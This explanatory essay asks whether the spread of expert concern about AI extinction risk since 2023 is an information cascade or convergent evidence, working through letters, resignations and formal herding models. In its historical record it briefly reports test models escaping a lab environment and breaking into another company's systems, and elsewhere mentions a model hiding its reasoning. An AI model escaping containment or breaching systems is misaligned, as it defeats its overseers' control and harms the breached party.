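# Telling an information cascade from convergent evidence in the rise of AI risk concern

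## What is being asked, and the record of rising concern

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) believe advanced systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A few writers raised the possibility decades ago, and many researchers, engineers and chief executives now express this concern in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies (the firms that train the most capable models) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement on the risk that capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

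An outsider who cannot test a frontier model herself has to decide how much these signatures should change her view, and the list of names doesn't show whether the signers reached their conclusions independently. If a thousand people had each found something out separately, the case would be close to settled, but if they had all taken the word of the same five people, she would learn little beyond what those five knew.

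Suppose a driver on a motorway sees fifteen cars ahead of her leave at an exit she had not planned to use. She can guess from this visible act what those drivers believe about the road. In the AI debate, the visible act is an *endorsement*, such as signing a letter, stating a probability of catastrophe or resigning in protest. A driver's *private signal* is whatever that driver knows about the road without looking at the other cars. Perhaps one driver can see smoke from her lorry, another is on the phone to a friend stuck in the jam, and a third passed the roadworks that morning. The fifteen cars are then *convergent evidence*, different pieces of information that point the same way, and the driver behind them should follow. If all fifteen drivers heard the same traffic bulletin, they are relying on *shared evidence*. The bulletin may well be right, but the fifteenth car adds very little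 to the first. A third possibility is that the drivers of the first two cars had a hint of trouble and everyone behind them turned because the cars ahead did, including drivers whose own maps showed a clear road. Economists call this an *information cascade*, in which people act the same way regardless of their private signals because others' earlier acts outweigh those signals.

The people in a cascade can all be acting sensibly, and the road may really be blocked. Whether an agreement is correct is a separate question from how it arose, but how it arose determines how much someone with no other evidence should rely on it.

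### The record from 1965 to October 2026

The argument is much older than the companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critical review by El Louadi (2025), traces it to a chain of three claims formulated by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014: AI systems begin to improve themselves at a growing rate (an "intelligence explosion"); this leads to superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability; and the superintelligence pursues aims that people did not intend, with lethal results. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* dates the original debates to online forums of the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the concern, at first expected AI to be friendly and later changed his mind. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* credits Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the internet forum LessWrong with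 spreading the concern among researchers. The concern therefore has few sources, which we would expect whether it spread through shared evidence or through a cascade.

Large-scale endorsement began in 2023. In March the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signers asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, left Google to speak freely about the risk (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). That month the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 300 AI scientists signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Center said the statement was meant to make severe concerns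 easier to voice.

Attention to AI risk then waned, despite several prominent warnings. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher there, resigned in May 2024, and Leike's public complaint about the company's safety culture drew 6.1 million views. In 2025 two widely read works, the scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put the case for concern in its starkest form. But according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, the "doomers" seemed for most of two years to be losing the argument, while discussion centred on what AI would do to the economy. As late as February 2026, Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made as he left Anthropic's safeguards team, drew only about a million views.

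This changed in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. About a week later, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts passed 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. That Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A week later, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported a letter in which more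 than 100 AI experts supported independent oversight of the leading companies.

The run continued on 13 October, when around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee how companies contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to bad engineering.

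So the endorsements came in two bursts about three years apart. The 2026 burst followed a publicly reported incident, and each endorsement in it after the first also followed other endorsements. At this scale, the order of events fits both people responding to the incident and people responding to each other.

### Two readings

Lichtenberg, the business editor of *Fortune*, comes closest to applying cascade theory directly to the record. He observes that Coxon said little that more senior people had not already said, at least four times since 2023, yet reached an audience many times larger. He attributes this partly to public anger about data centres, which had primed people to distrust the industry, and partly to a cascade, which he says "can result in the appearance of far more agreement than may actually exist". He draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein,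 whose "availability cascade" is a chain reaction in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. He adds that such a process can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. His evidence, however, is limited to how many people looked at a post. Even if a hundred million readers were caught in a cascade, the few hundred specialists who set it off may not have been.

Other critics are blunter. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* refers to the "AI-building hive mind", and its author demands to know where insiders get their probabilities but also warns against dismissing the warnings by reflex. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* calls the numbers speculation that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer quoted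 by Scripps News, objects that nobody could show the claim to be wrong: "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments."

People often confuse Khlaaf's objection with the charge of copying. If no observation could bear on whether AI will cause extinction, then nobody has an informative private signal, and the agreement cannot be convergent evidence. That would not settle whether the believers copied one another, found the same bad argument persuasive, or had something to sell. The last explanation has advocates. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed, and Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes how often people have dismissed executives' warnings as marketing.

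Defenders reply that experts reached the view by examining the case for it. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun and treats this as a sign of an immature field. It concludes: "As always, you've just got to evaluate the arguments." This is decent advice for a reader with time, but it is weaker than it looks as an account of how the experts came to agree, because people who all evaluated the same arguments have shared evidence. Each competent reader who checks an argument and finds no hole in it does add some evidence, since a bad argument might have failed the check, but adds less the more similar the readers are in training and assumptions.

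Some signers of the July letter claim more than that. Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher and a vice-president at Meta, pointed to her own evaluation work, in which AI agents found and exploited vulnerabilities in real software. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities he still found the recent pace "a shock". Both describe private signals, or at least evidence they gathered first-hand. Stephanie Chan, also of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that in recent years the speed of progress had surprised her every few months. She also cited the prominent leaders who support an ability to slow down, so her comment combines her own evidence with other people's opinions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, which is not a claim about evidence. Only 76 of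 the 1,171 signers left any comment, and people with first-hand evidence are presumably keener to explain themselves than people who signed because a colleague did.

A third possibility is a "preference cascade", in which people who already held a view privately begin to say so because others have. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, describes the autumn's events this way in *AI #189*. If that is right, the opinions are older than the endorsements, and the rush of September shows only when it became safe to speak. *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, published by From the New World, uses the same term to forecast a shift against AI safety, a movement it calls "entirely unscientific". Since both sides can apply the term to any shift in opinion, it can't settle the question until someone specifies what would count against it.

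### Whose opinion, which act, which claim

Much of the dispute is hard to settle because the people involved are talking about different things. Testing for a cascade requires specifying the claim that people are supposed to have copied, and the endorsements of the last few years do not all support the same claim.

| Act | Who acted | What they committed themselves to |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence statement, 2023 | Researchers, executives, public figures | The risk of extinction deserves priority; no probability, no call to slow down |
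| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Laboratory staff and executives | The US government should support work on tools for pacing development; no mention of extinction |
| Hubinger's post, September 2026 | One laboratory employee | A chance above 10% of extinction within ten years |
| Amodei's stated odds | One executive | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | About 400 scientists | An international body should set containment standards and keep a register of incidents |

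"AI could cause extinction", "the chance exceeds 10%" and "development should slow" are different claims, and a person can accept one without accepting all three. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may want a slowdown because the stakes are so high. Amodei gave his 25% while running a company that builds frontier models, and the number does not refer to extinction alone. People call such figures *p(doom)*, a stated probability of extinction or some comparable catastrophe, but the definition varies between speakers and can vary even within one speaker's statements. Lichtenberg gives Hinton's odds of catastrophe as 10% to 20%, while according to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, his "independent personal assessment" of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%. These numbers need not conflict, because the higher one may be his *independent impression*, what he would believe on his own evidence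 alone, and the lower one his *all-things-considered belief*, after he has allowed for colleagues who disagree. The independent impression is the useful one for diagnosing a cascade, but people seldom volunteer it.

Claims also get stronger as people repeat them, so a reader who tallies opinion from headlines will count endorsements that nobody made. The July signers asked for tools to pace development later. Gold's report opened with staff urging the government "to slow the pace", and the Los Angeles Times turned the request into a call for "a global slowdown". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly reported that the statement doesn't demand a stop or a pause. Hubinger's estimate also changed in the retelling. The newspaper's article has him speaking of "the next decade", but the summary above it attributes the figure to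 Anthropic's "researchers", plural, and to "this decade", which leaves three or four years instead of ten.

The signers also disagreed among themselves. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. The letter's wording allowed for such differences. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the text because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face", and in the same post took the signatures as strong evidence of support for preventing human extinction. The first point weakens the second, because a signature compatible with many beliefs is weaker evidence for any one of them.

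These acts also differ in how much people give up or risk. Someone who resigns gives up a salary. Signing a letter that one's own chief scientist has already signed carries very little risk, at least at the companies that welcomed the letter. Reading a post requires no sacrifice or commitment, yet Lichtenberg at one point treats the views on X as 100 million accounts that had declared the subject open. One post from Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views and 119,000 likes, roughly one like for every 200 views, when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced it.

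Then there is the matter of whose opinion. Five populations recur in the data, and they differ in what they can see and whom they listen to:

- *Machine-learning researchers* publish in the field, many of them at universities, and know the methods without necessarily having access to unreleased models.
- *Laboratory staff* work at the frontier companies. They see the most and also spend their days with one another, so they have the best private signals and the best opportunity to copy.
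- *Executives* see much of the same evidence, but have investors, regulators and rivals in mind when they speak. The July letter lists them as employees, which blurs the count.
- *Trained forecasters* make predictions for a living or a hobby and keep score. The most accurate of them, whom researchers call superforecasters, put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at about half the AI experts' figure in a 2026 survey.
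- *The general public* depends almost wholly on what others report, and its unease about AI has several causes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lichtenberg cites, 77% of respondents worried about electricity prices.

A cascade in one of these groups does not prove a cascade in another. The same holds for the links in the argument that El Louadi traces to Good and Bostrom. A laboratory employee who watches models take over more of her team's research each month has a private signal about the first link, self-improvement. She may have no evidence of her own that a superintelligence would be lethal, and believe it because people she respects do. Her signature would then rest on convergent evidence for one claim and on other people's judgement for the other.

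## How an information cascade forms

That employee can sensibly sign on her colleagues' judgement, because they may know things that she doesn't, and their signatures are some evidence of what they know. The problem arises if those colleagues reasoned the same way about the people who signed before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out what happens then in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and most later writers use their version. Banerjee (1992) independently reached essentially the same result in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

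In the simplest model, a claim is either true or false, with even odds at the start. Each person receives one private signal, which is correct with probability *p*, the *signal precision*. Precision is above one half, so the signal is informative, and below one, so it can be wrong. The signals are independent of each other, given whether the claim is true. People then decide in turn whether to endorse the claim, and each wants only to be right. Each person sees all the earlier decisions but nobody else's signal.

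If *p* = 0.6, each signal is a weak hint. A person gets a favourable signal 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, so the signal's *likelihood ratio* is 1.5. From even odds, one favourable signal raises the odds that the claim is true to 1.5 to 1, and a second raises them to 2.25 to 1. An unfavourable signal divides the odds by 1.5, so it cancels a favourable one, and only the difference between the two counts matters.

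The model also needs a rule for ties. Here, a person whose information is evenly balanced follows her own signal, as in the review *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). In the 1992 paper she flips a coin instead, which changes the figures but not the pattern.

### The first four people

In the review's example, the first four people are Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Ann has no earlier choices to observe, so she endorses the claim if her signal is favourable and declines if it isn't. Everyone after her can therefore infer her signal from her choice.

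Suppose Ann endorses. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he knows of two favourable signals and endorses. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, and by the tie rule he follows his own signal and declines. So Bob's choice reveals his signal too.

If both have endorsed, Carol knows that both held favourable signals. Her own signal would either make three favourable signals or leave two favourable signals against one unfavourable, which still puts the odds at 1.5 to 1 in favour. Carol weighs all this evidence correctly and endorses whatever her own signal is, which makes her the first person in an information cascade.

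Dan sees three endorsements, but he can work out that Carol would have endorsed whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from hers. Like Carol, he has the first two signals plus his own, so he also endorses regardless of his own signal. If Carol and Dan both hold unfavourable signals, the four have two signals on each side, and comparing notes would show them that the signals cancel out. But they can't compare notes, so the fifth person sees four endorsements and endorses too.

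If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out, and Carol would have been in Ann's position and Dan in Bob's. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the 1992 paper, compares this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one side leads by two. A cascade usually starts quickly. At *p* = 0.6, the first pair agrees 52% of the time, and the chance that ten people have acted without starting a cascade is about 2.5%. On average, fewer than four people act on their own signals before a cascade begins, and the group never learns what information everyone else had.

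The result depends heavily on who goes first. If the first four signals are favourable, favourable, unfavourable, unfavourable, everyone endorses, but if the same four come in the opposite order, nobody does.

Banerjee illustrates this with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners choose in turn, and all of them know beforehand that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine have private signals that B is better, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there. She would have chosen A with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and also goes to A. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled information would make it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone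 to B, and so would everyone after him. She made the best choice she could for herself, but it left the other ninety-eight worse off.

Banerjee's formal model has investors instead of diners. They are looking for the one good asset on a continuous range, and some of them have no signal at all. But the same loss of information causes the result, and he concludes from this that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

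How often is a cascade right? Under the own-signal rule, every cascade starts from a pair of people whose signals matched, after any earlier pairs cancelled out. Both signals are correct with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². So the chance that a cascade is correct is

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

This comes to 0.692 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.845 at *p* = 0.7. Someone who ignored the crowd would be right 60% or 70% of the time, so joining a cascade is more accurate than deciding alone. But that accuracy is low given the information available. If a hundred people with 60% signals each decided without seeing the others, there would be about a 97% chance that more than half of them were right.

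The 1992 paper gives lower figures because Bob flips a coin when his signal contradicts Ann's. He then copies her half the time, so two matching acts don't guarantee two matching signals. The chance of a correct cascade becomes *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], which is 0.63 at *p* = 0.6 and 0.75 at *p* = 0.7.

### What a crowd is worth

If an outsider sees that a hundred people have all endorsed the claim, and knows that they acted in turn as in the model, she can infer two favourable signals from the first two endorsements. She learns nothing from the other ninety-eight, because those people would have endorsed the claim whatever their own signals were. Her odds that the claim is true should be 2.25 to 1, the same as after the second endorsement.

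By contrast, when a hundred people decide without knowing what the others did, each decision reveals that person's signal. If they split 60 to 40 in favour, forty of the favourable signals cancel the forty unfavourable ones, leaving twenty. The odds in favour are then 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300 to 1, even though the field looks divided.

| | A hundred in a cascade, all endorsing | A hundred deciding blind, split 60 to 40 |
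|---|---|---|
| Signals that the acts reveal | 2 | 100 |
| Odds that the claim is true | 2.25 to 1 | About 3,300 to 1 |
| Odds after one contrary public signal | 1.5 to 1 | About 2,200 to 1 |
| Contrary signals needed to reach even odds | 2 | 20 |

A blind vote of 51 to 49 also leaves a net two signals in favor of the majority, so it provides exactly as much evidence as the unanimous cascade. An outsider who only counts heads can therefore mistake the cascade for overwhelming evidence and the blind vote for a dispute too close to take a side in.

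A blind vote of a hundred to nil would be far stronger evidence than either, but with signals this weak it would almost never happen. Even if the claim were true, the chance would be 0.6 to the power 100, or less than one in a billion trillion. In the sequential model, complete agreement from the first person onward happens 52% of the time. A hundred people deciding independently would need signals of about 99% precision to have even a one-in-three chance of all agreeing on a true claim. So where the evidence is hard to read, unanimity is a reason to suspect that the judgements were not independent, though the cause could be shared evidence rather than copying.

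The crowd's endorsements can be worth even less than two signals. Suppose Ann's signal has a precision of 0.61 and everyone else's has a precision of 0.6. Bob defers to Ann even when his own signal is unfavourable, because hers is more reliable. The cascade therefore starts with him, and a hundred endorsements are worth a little under 1.6 to 1. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people like Ann "fashion leaders". If her precision were 0.59 instead, Bob would act on his own signal, a hundred endorsements would be worth nearly 2.2 to 1, and everyone from the third person onward would be better off.

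The authors expect something similar in science. Few physicists can check the evidence for every major theory, so they have to accept many of their colleagues' verdicts, and a theory's spread should depend partly on the reputation of its first champions. The same would hold for a warning about AI if eminent researchers spoke first and others deferred to them. Their eminence would make the first endorsement more informative, but the deference it prompted would make later endorsements less informative.

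Some institutions guard against this. The later review notes that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that some courts, such as those of the US Navy, still use similar orders. A junior judge who votes first has to use her own judgement, so the senior judge can learn from her vote.

### One contrary signal

Suppose that after the hundred endorsements, a piece of *public evidence* against the claim appears. Public evidence is first-hand information that everyone can see, such as a test result. This piece is as precise as any one person's private signal.

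In the cascade, the odds fall from 2.25:1 to 1.5:1. The 101st person endorses if her own signal is favourable. If it is unfavourable, the evidence is exactly balanced, so she follows her signal and declines. For the first time since Bob, a person's choice depends on their private signal. In this sense the cascade has broken, and the authors call its tendency to break under such a small shock *fragility*.

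A cascade that breaks usually does not reverse. The 101st person has a 52% chance of holding a favourable signal. If she endorses, those in favour lead by two again and the cascade resumes, so an onlooker would see no interruption. If she declines, the crowd is equally likely to settle on either side. One contrary signal therefore gives the crowd about a 24% chance of ending up on the opposite side, which is a large effect for one weak signal set against a hundred endorsements.

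The contrary signal barely changes the blind crowd's estimate. The odds that the claim is true fall from about 3,300 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1, which lowers the probability from 99.97% to 99.95%. It would take nineteen more contrary signals to balance the evidence evenly.

The tie rule also affects how precise a public signal must be to break the cascade. Under the own-signal rule, it must be at least as precise as a private signal. In the 1992 paper, a less precise one is enough, because Bob may have flipped a coin, so people trust the cascade less. With *p* = 0.6, a public signal that is right just 54% of the time is enough. The cascade is fragile under either rule because people in it know that it contains little more information than each of them holds privately.

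Even a small chance that the right answer has changed can break a cascade. In an example with more precise signals (*p* = 0.9, with ties settled by coin flip), Bikhchandani and colleagues suppose there is a 5% chance that the right answer switches after a hundred people have acted. The chance that the crowd switches is over 9%, nearly twice as high. People never had much confidence in the cascade, so even a slight doubt about whether it is out of date leads them to rely on their own signals again, and those signals are sometimes wrong.

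Because cascades are fragile, a crowd can recover from a bad start. The authors calculated how often the thousandth person would be in a correct cascade at *p* = 0.75, again with coin flips. With no public evidence, the figure is 81%. It rises to 86% if an average of one public signal appears over the thousand decisions, and to 98% if an average of ten do. Agreement that has lasted through a good deal of public evidence therefore deserves more trust than untested agreement, even if both began as cascades.

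A cascade can also break without any news if someone is better informed or ignores the crowd. At *p* = 0.6, someone whose signal has a precision above about 0.69 will follow it even when it contradicts the crowd. In *How fragile are information cascades?*, Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) studied groups in which a few people always act on their own signals and nobody knows who they are. When *p* = 0.6, these people dissent from a wrong cascade 60% of the time and from a right one 40% of the time. If dissenters keep appearing at the higher rate, everyone else can eventually infer that the crowd is wrong.

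A large group needs few of these people, and the best number grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. In the paper's classroom example, students guess the main colour in an urn that holds two balls of one colour and one of the other, so *p* is two thirds. Under the paper's formula, roughly the first 35 students should announce the colour they drew regardless of earlier announcements, and the thousandth student should have about a one in thirty chance of doing so. More independence than this would add unnecessary mistakes, because people who ignore the crowd are often wrong.

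### Why other kinds of conformity harden

People conform for many reasons besides learning from each other. The 1992 paper lists three that can also keep a group on a bad choice: punishment for deviating, practical gains from doing what others do, and simply wanting to fit in. All three get stronger as the crowd grows. If every colleague who signs a letter makes it a little more awkward to refuse, the hundredth person is under far more pressure than the third. Similarly, a video format becomes more useful as more households own it, and bell-bottom jeans become more attractive to people who want to fit in as more people wear them. Weak contrary evidence will rarely outweigh these pressures, and the more people conform, the stronger the evidence has to be.

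In a cascade, the hundredth person faces the same odds as Carol did, 2.25 to 1, because the people who joined after Bob added no evidence, however many there were. Evidence that would have changed Carol's mind will still change the millionth person's.

Conformity under pressure sometimes collapses suddenly too. Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that Timur Kuran had already shown that a small push can end behaviour enforced by sanctions if people happen to be close to switching. A cascade differs in that it brings people close to switching every time, because it starts as soon as the public evidence slightly outweighs a single private signal.

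Evidence from real crowds fits the model less neatly. The authors offer tonsillectomy as a possible cascade. For decades, surgeons removed children's tonsils more or less routinely, without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others three times as much, and the only explanation researchers could find was local medical opinion. That looks like doctors following the doctors around them. The example is much less informative about fragility, because the authors do not identify a small piece of news that ended the practice.

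Another of their cases is a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a new hybrid corn. The share who planted it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947, but two years later it was down to 3%. But the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse, and eating a crop for a season or two gives people more than a weak signal. One would expect this sharp reversal if each of them had found out for themselves that they disliked the corn.

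The authors also accept that real cases usually mix several of these forces. A run of endorsements could begin as a cascade and become harder to reverse once people stood to lose something by refusing to join. Signs of fragility would then appear early in the run and fade.

### Identical acts without a cascade

Whether a person is in a cascade depends on what she would have done with a different private signal, which her act alone does not reveal. In their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues repeatedly warn against calling any long run of identical acts a cascade. They use a separate word, *herd*, for a group in which everyone does the same thing from some point on.

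Ann, Bob and Carol all endorsed, so their actions look the same to an observer. But Ann and Bob would have declined if their signals had been unfavourable, while Carol would have endorsed anyway. Carol is therefore the only one in a cascade, even if her own signal was favourable.

A herd can also form without anyone being in a cascade. Everyone in it may have received a favourable signal, or some signals may be so strong that anyone who received one could still break ranks, though nobody does. Someone can also ignore her private signal, as a person in a cascade does, without joining the herd. When a choice becomes less attractive as more people make it, she may decide against it purely because of how many people have already made it, and her decision ends the run.

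This makes the comments that some of the July signers left harder to interpret. If the claim is true and *p* is 0.6, then 60% of the people in a cascade hold favourable signals of their own. They can describe their evidence honestly even though they would have endorsed without it. When the computer-security researcher Dawn Song pointed to her own evaluations of AI agents, she showed that she had a private signal, but not that she would have refused to sign had the agents failed. Her comment is still more useful to an outsider than her signature, because it discloses the signal, and a reader can weigh the evaluations without knowing what else persuaded her.

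## Other explanations of agreement and what each predicts

Finance researchers define herding by the kind of counterfactual that Dawn Song's comment leaves open. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) says an investor herds if seeing other people's decisions reverses the one she would have made alone. Investors can also act alike without herding, as when thousands sell shares in the same week because they have all read that interest rates jumped. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and warn that telling it apart from real herding in market data "may even be impossible".

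They have difficulty partly because trading records do not include what the traders believed. The AI debate has better data on beliefs, because people publish their probability estimates and answer anonymous surveys. These data help distinguish the rival explanations only if the explanations predict different things.

### Separate evidence and common evidence

Suppose one researcher finds that a model conceals its reasoning, another watches a model break out of a test environment, and a third has spent years studying how operators lose control of chemical plants. Each would be worried without the other two. This is convergent evidence, and it stays convergent if the three talk. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when people can see each other's signals as well as each other's choices, the whole group eventually settles on the same, correct action. So the fact that people influenced one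 another does not show that they were in a cascade, because they may have shared their evidence and not only their conclusions.

Suppose instead that all three read the same book and found it persuasive. They have shared evidence, which people often lump together with cascades because in both cases agreement is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. But Carol, the third person in the cascade model, endorses regardless of her own signal, while a reader of the book would have declined if she had found a hole in the argument. The reader's endorsement therefore depends on her own assessment. Bikhchandani and Sharma allow for this when they note that a private signal can be a person's judgement of how good some public information is. The hundredth reader also adds little, but that is because she will probably miss any mistake that ninety-nine similar readers missed.

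Whether agreement comes from a cascade or from shared evidence affects how an outsider can learn more. In a cascade of a hundred people, each person has a private signal, and she could recover the ninety-eight that stayed hidden by asking everyone what they knew before they looked at anyone else. If their shared evidence were a single book, they would all name that book in answer to the same question. She would learn more by reading it, or by finding someone with a different background to read it.

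### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Shared evidence reduces the value of a crowd by an amount that one can calculate. Suppose each of *n* people gives an estimate that equals the truth plus an error. The errors all have the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The average of the estimates then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

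If the errors were unrelated, the average of *m* estimates would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as reliable:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In the simplest case, *r* is the share of each person's error variance that comes from something they all share, such as the book. Individual errors cancel out as the crowd grows, but the shared error remains, so *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*.

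For the 1,171 signers of the July letter, a correlation (*r*) of 0.1 gives an effective number of about 10 independent opinions. If the list grew to 1,386 names, that number would rise from 9.92 to 9.94. At the same correlation, the second person adds 0.8 of an independent opinion, the tenth adds about 0.25, and the hundredth adds less than 0.01. The result is very sensitive to *r*. The signers would count as 92 independent people at *r* = 0.01 and as two at *r* = 0.5.

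The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody can infer the true correlation from the level of agreement, because it is a correlation between *errors*, and people who are all correct agree perfectly whatever they have read. We can observe errors only after a question is settled, which happens daily for weather forecasts but hasn't happened for human extinction.

The formula also assumes that everyone is equally reliable and that the outsider takes a plain average. Some pairs of people can be more correlated than others, since *r* can be the average over all pairs, but she could then do better by giving the more independent people more weight. The formula also assumes that errors don't lean one way from the start. If people who already fear AI are the ones who go to work on AI safety, the average will be biased the same way however many of them she asks. Finally, the formula assumes that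 people are counted whatever their opinion, whereas only people who agree with a letter sign it. Ten independent signers are weaker evidence if many equally independent colleagues read the letter and didn't sign.

An outsider often can't see who relied on a common source. Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, modelled what a rational observer in that position should infer from a run of identical choices. In the model, people choose in turn, and each either draws a fresh private signal or, with some fixed probability, consults one source that gives everyone the same answer. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not which of them came from the source. Wang has in mind financial analysts who ask the same AI system about a stock, but the same reasoning would apply if the source were a book.

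Suppose half the people consult the source, and the source and the private signals both have a precision of 0.6. The first endorsement puts the odds at 1.5 to 1, as before. The second would raise them to 2.25 to 1 if it were certainly independent. But there is a one in four chance that both people consulted the source, in which case the second endorsement adds no information, so the observer should raise her odds only to about 1.9 to 1. These odds still outweigh one contrary signal, so everyone from the third person onward is in a cascade, and the odds stay at about 1.9 to 1 even after a hundred endorsements.

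Wang identifies two opposing effects. A common source makes long runs more likely, but rational people know this and trust long runs less, so they may keep using their own signals for longer. When the source is less precise than the private signals and people settle ties by coin flip, the second effect is stronger if few people use the source, so the crowd goes wrong less often than it would without it. If more than half use it, the crowd goes wrong more often. If people settle ties by following their own signals, any use of a less precise source makes the crowd go wrong more often.

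Someone who has consulted a very good source will contradict even a long run of endorsements, because she trusts the source more than she trusts the crowd. Her dissent reveals the source's conclusion, and everyone after her follows it. When private signals have a precision of 0.6, this happens if the source's precision is above about 0.69. From then on, the crowd is wrong exactly when the source is wrong. If the source is right 95% of the time, the odds that the crowd is right are 19 to 1, far higher than in an ordinary cascade, but an observer could have had the same odds from the source alone. For sources of intermediate precision, Wang finds that a slight improvement can, at some points, raise the crowd's chance of error by three or four percentage points when private signals have a precision of 0.7 and a tenth of people use the source.

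In the model, everyone who consults the source reads it the same way. But two researchers can read the same book and form different opinions, so the model probably overstates how redundant readers' opinions are when the source offers arguments rather than forecasts.

### Reputation and hidden opinion

The explanations so far assume that people say what they believe. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes managers who might not say what they believe. These managers imitate other managers and disregard substantial private information because they worry about how the labour market will judge them.

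In Scharfstein and Stein's model, each manager is either able or not, and doesn't know which. Able managers receive informative signals and the rest receive noise. The market judges a manager's ability from what she chose and how the investment turned out. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able managers to make similar mistakes. If they do, a disagreement between a manager and her predecessor suggests that one or both of them are not able. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2015), a reprint of their 2000 comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that herding usually arises without this condition.

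Suppose an investment has a 55% chance of success, half of all managers are able, and an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time. The first manager invests, which reveals a good signal. The second has a bad signal, which cancels the first, so her estimate of success returns to 55%. If the market assumes her choice reflects her own signal, it will put her chance of being able at 62% if she turns out to be right and 29% if she turns out to be wrong. Investing is slightly more likely to be right, so she invests and doesn't reveal her bad signal.

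A manager who cared only about the truth would also have invested at 55%, if gains and losses were equal. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that in this special case herding for reputation and herding for information produce the same behaviour, though the motives are unrelated. The behaviour differs when the payoffs are unequal. If a failed investment lost far more than a successful one earned, the truth-seeking manager would not invest at 55%, but the one guarding her reputation still would. When many people, one after another, endorse a claim to protect their standing, the result is a *reputational cascade*.

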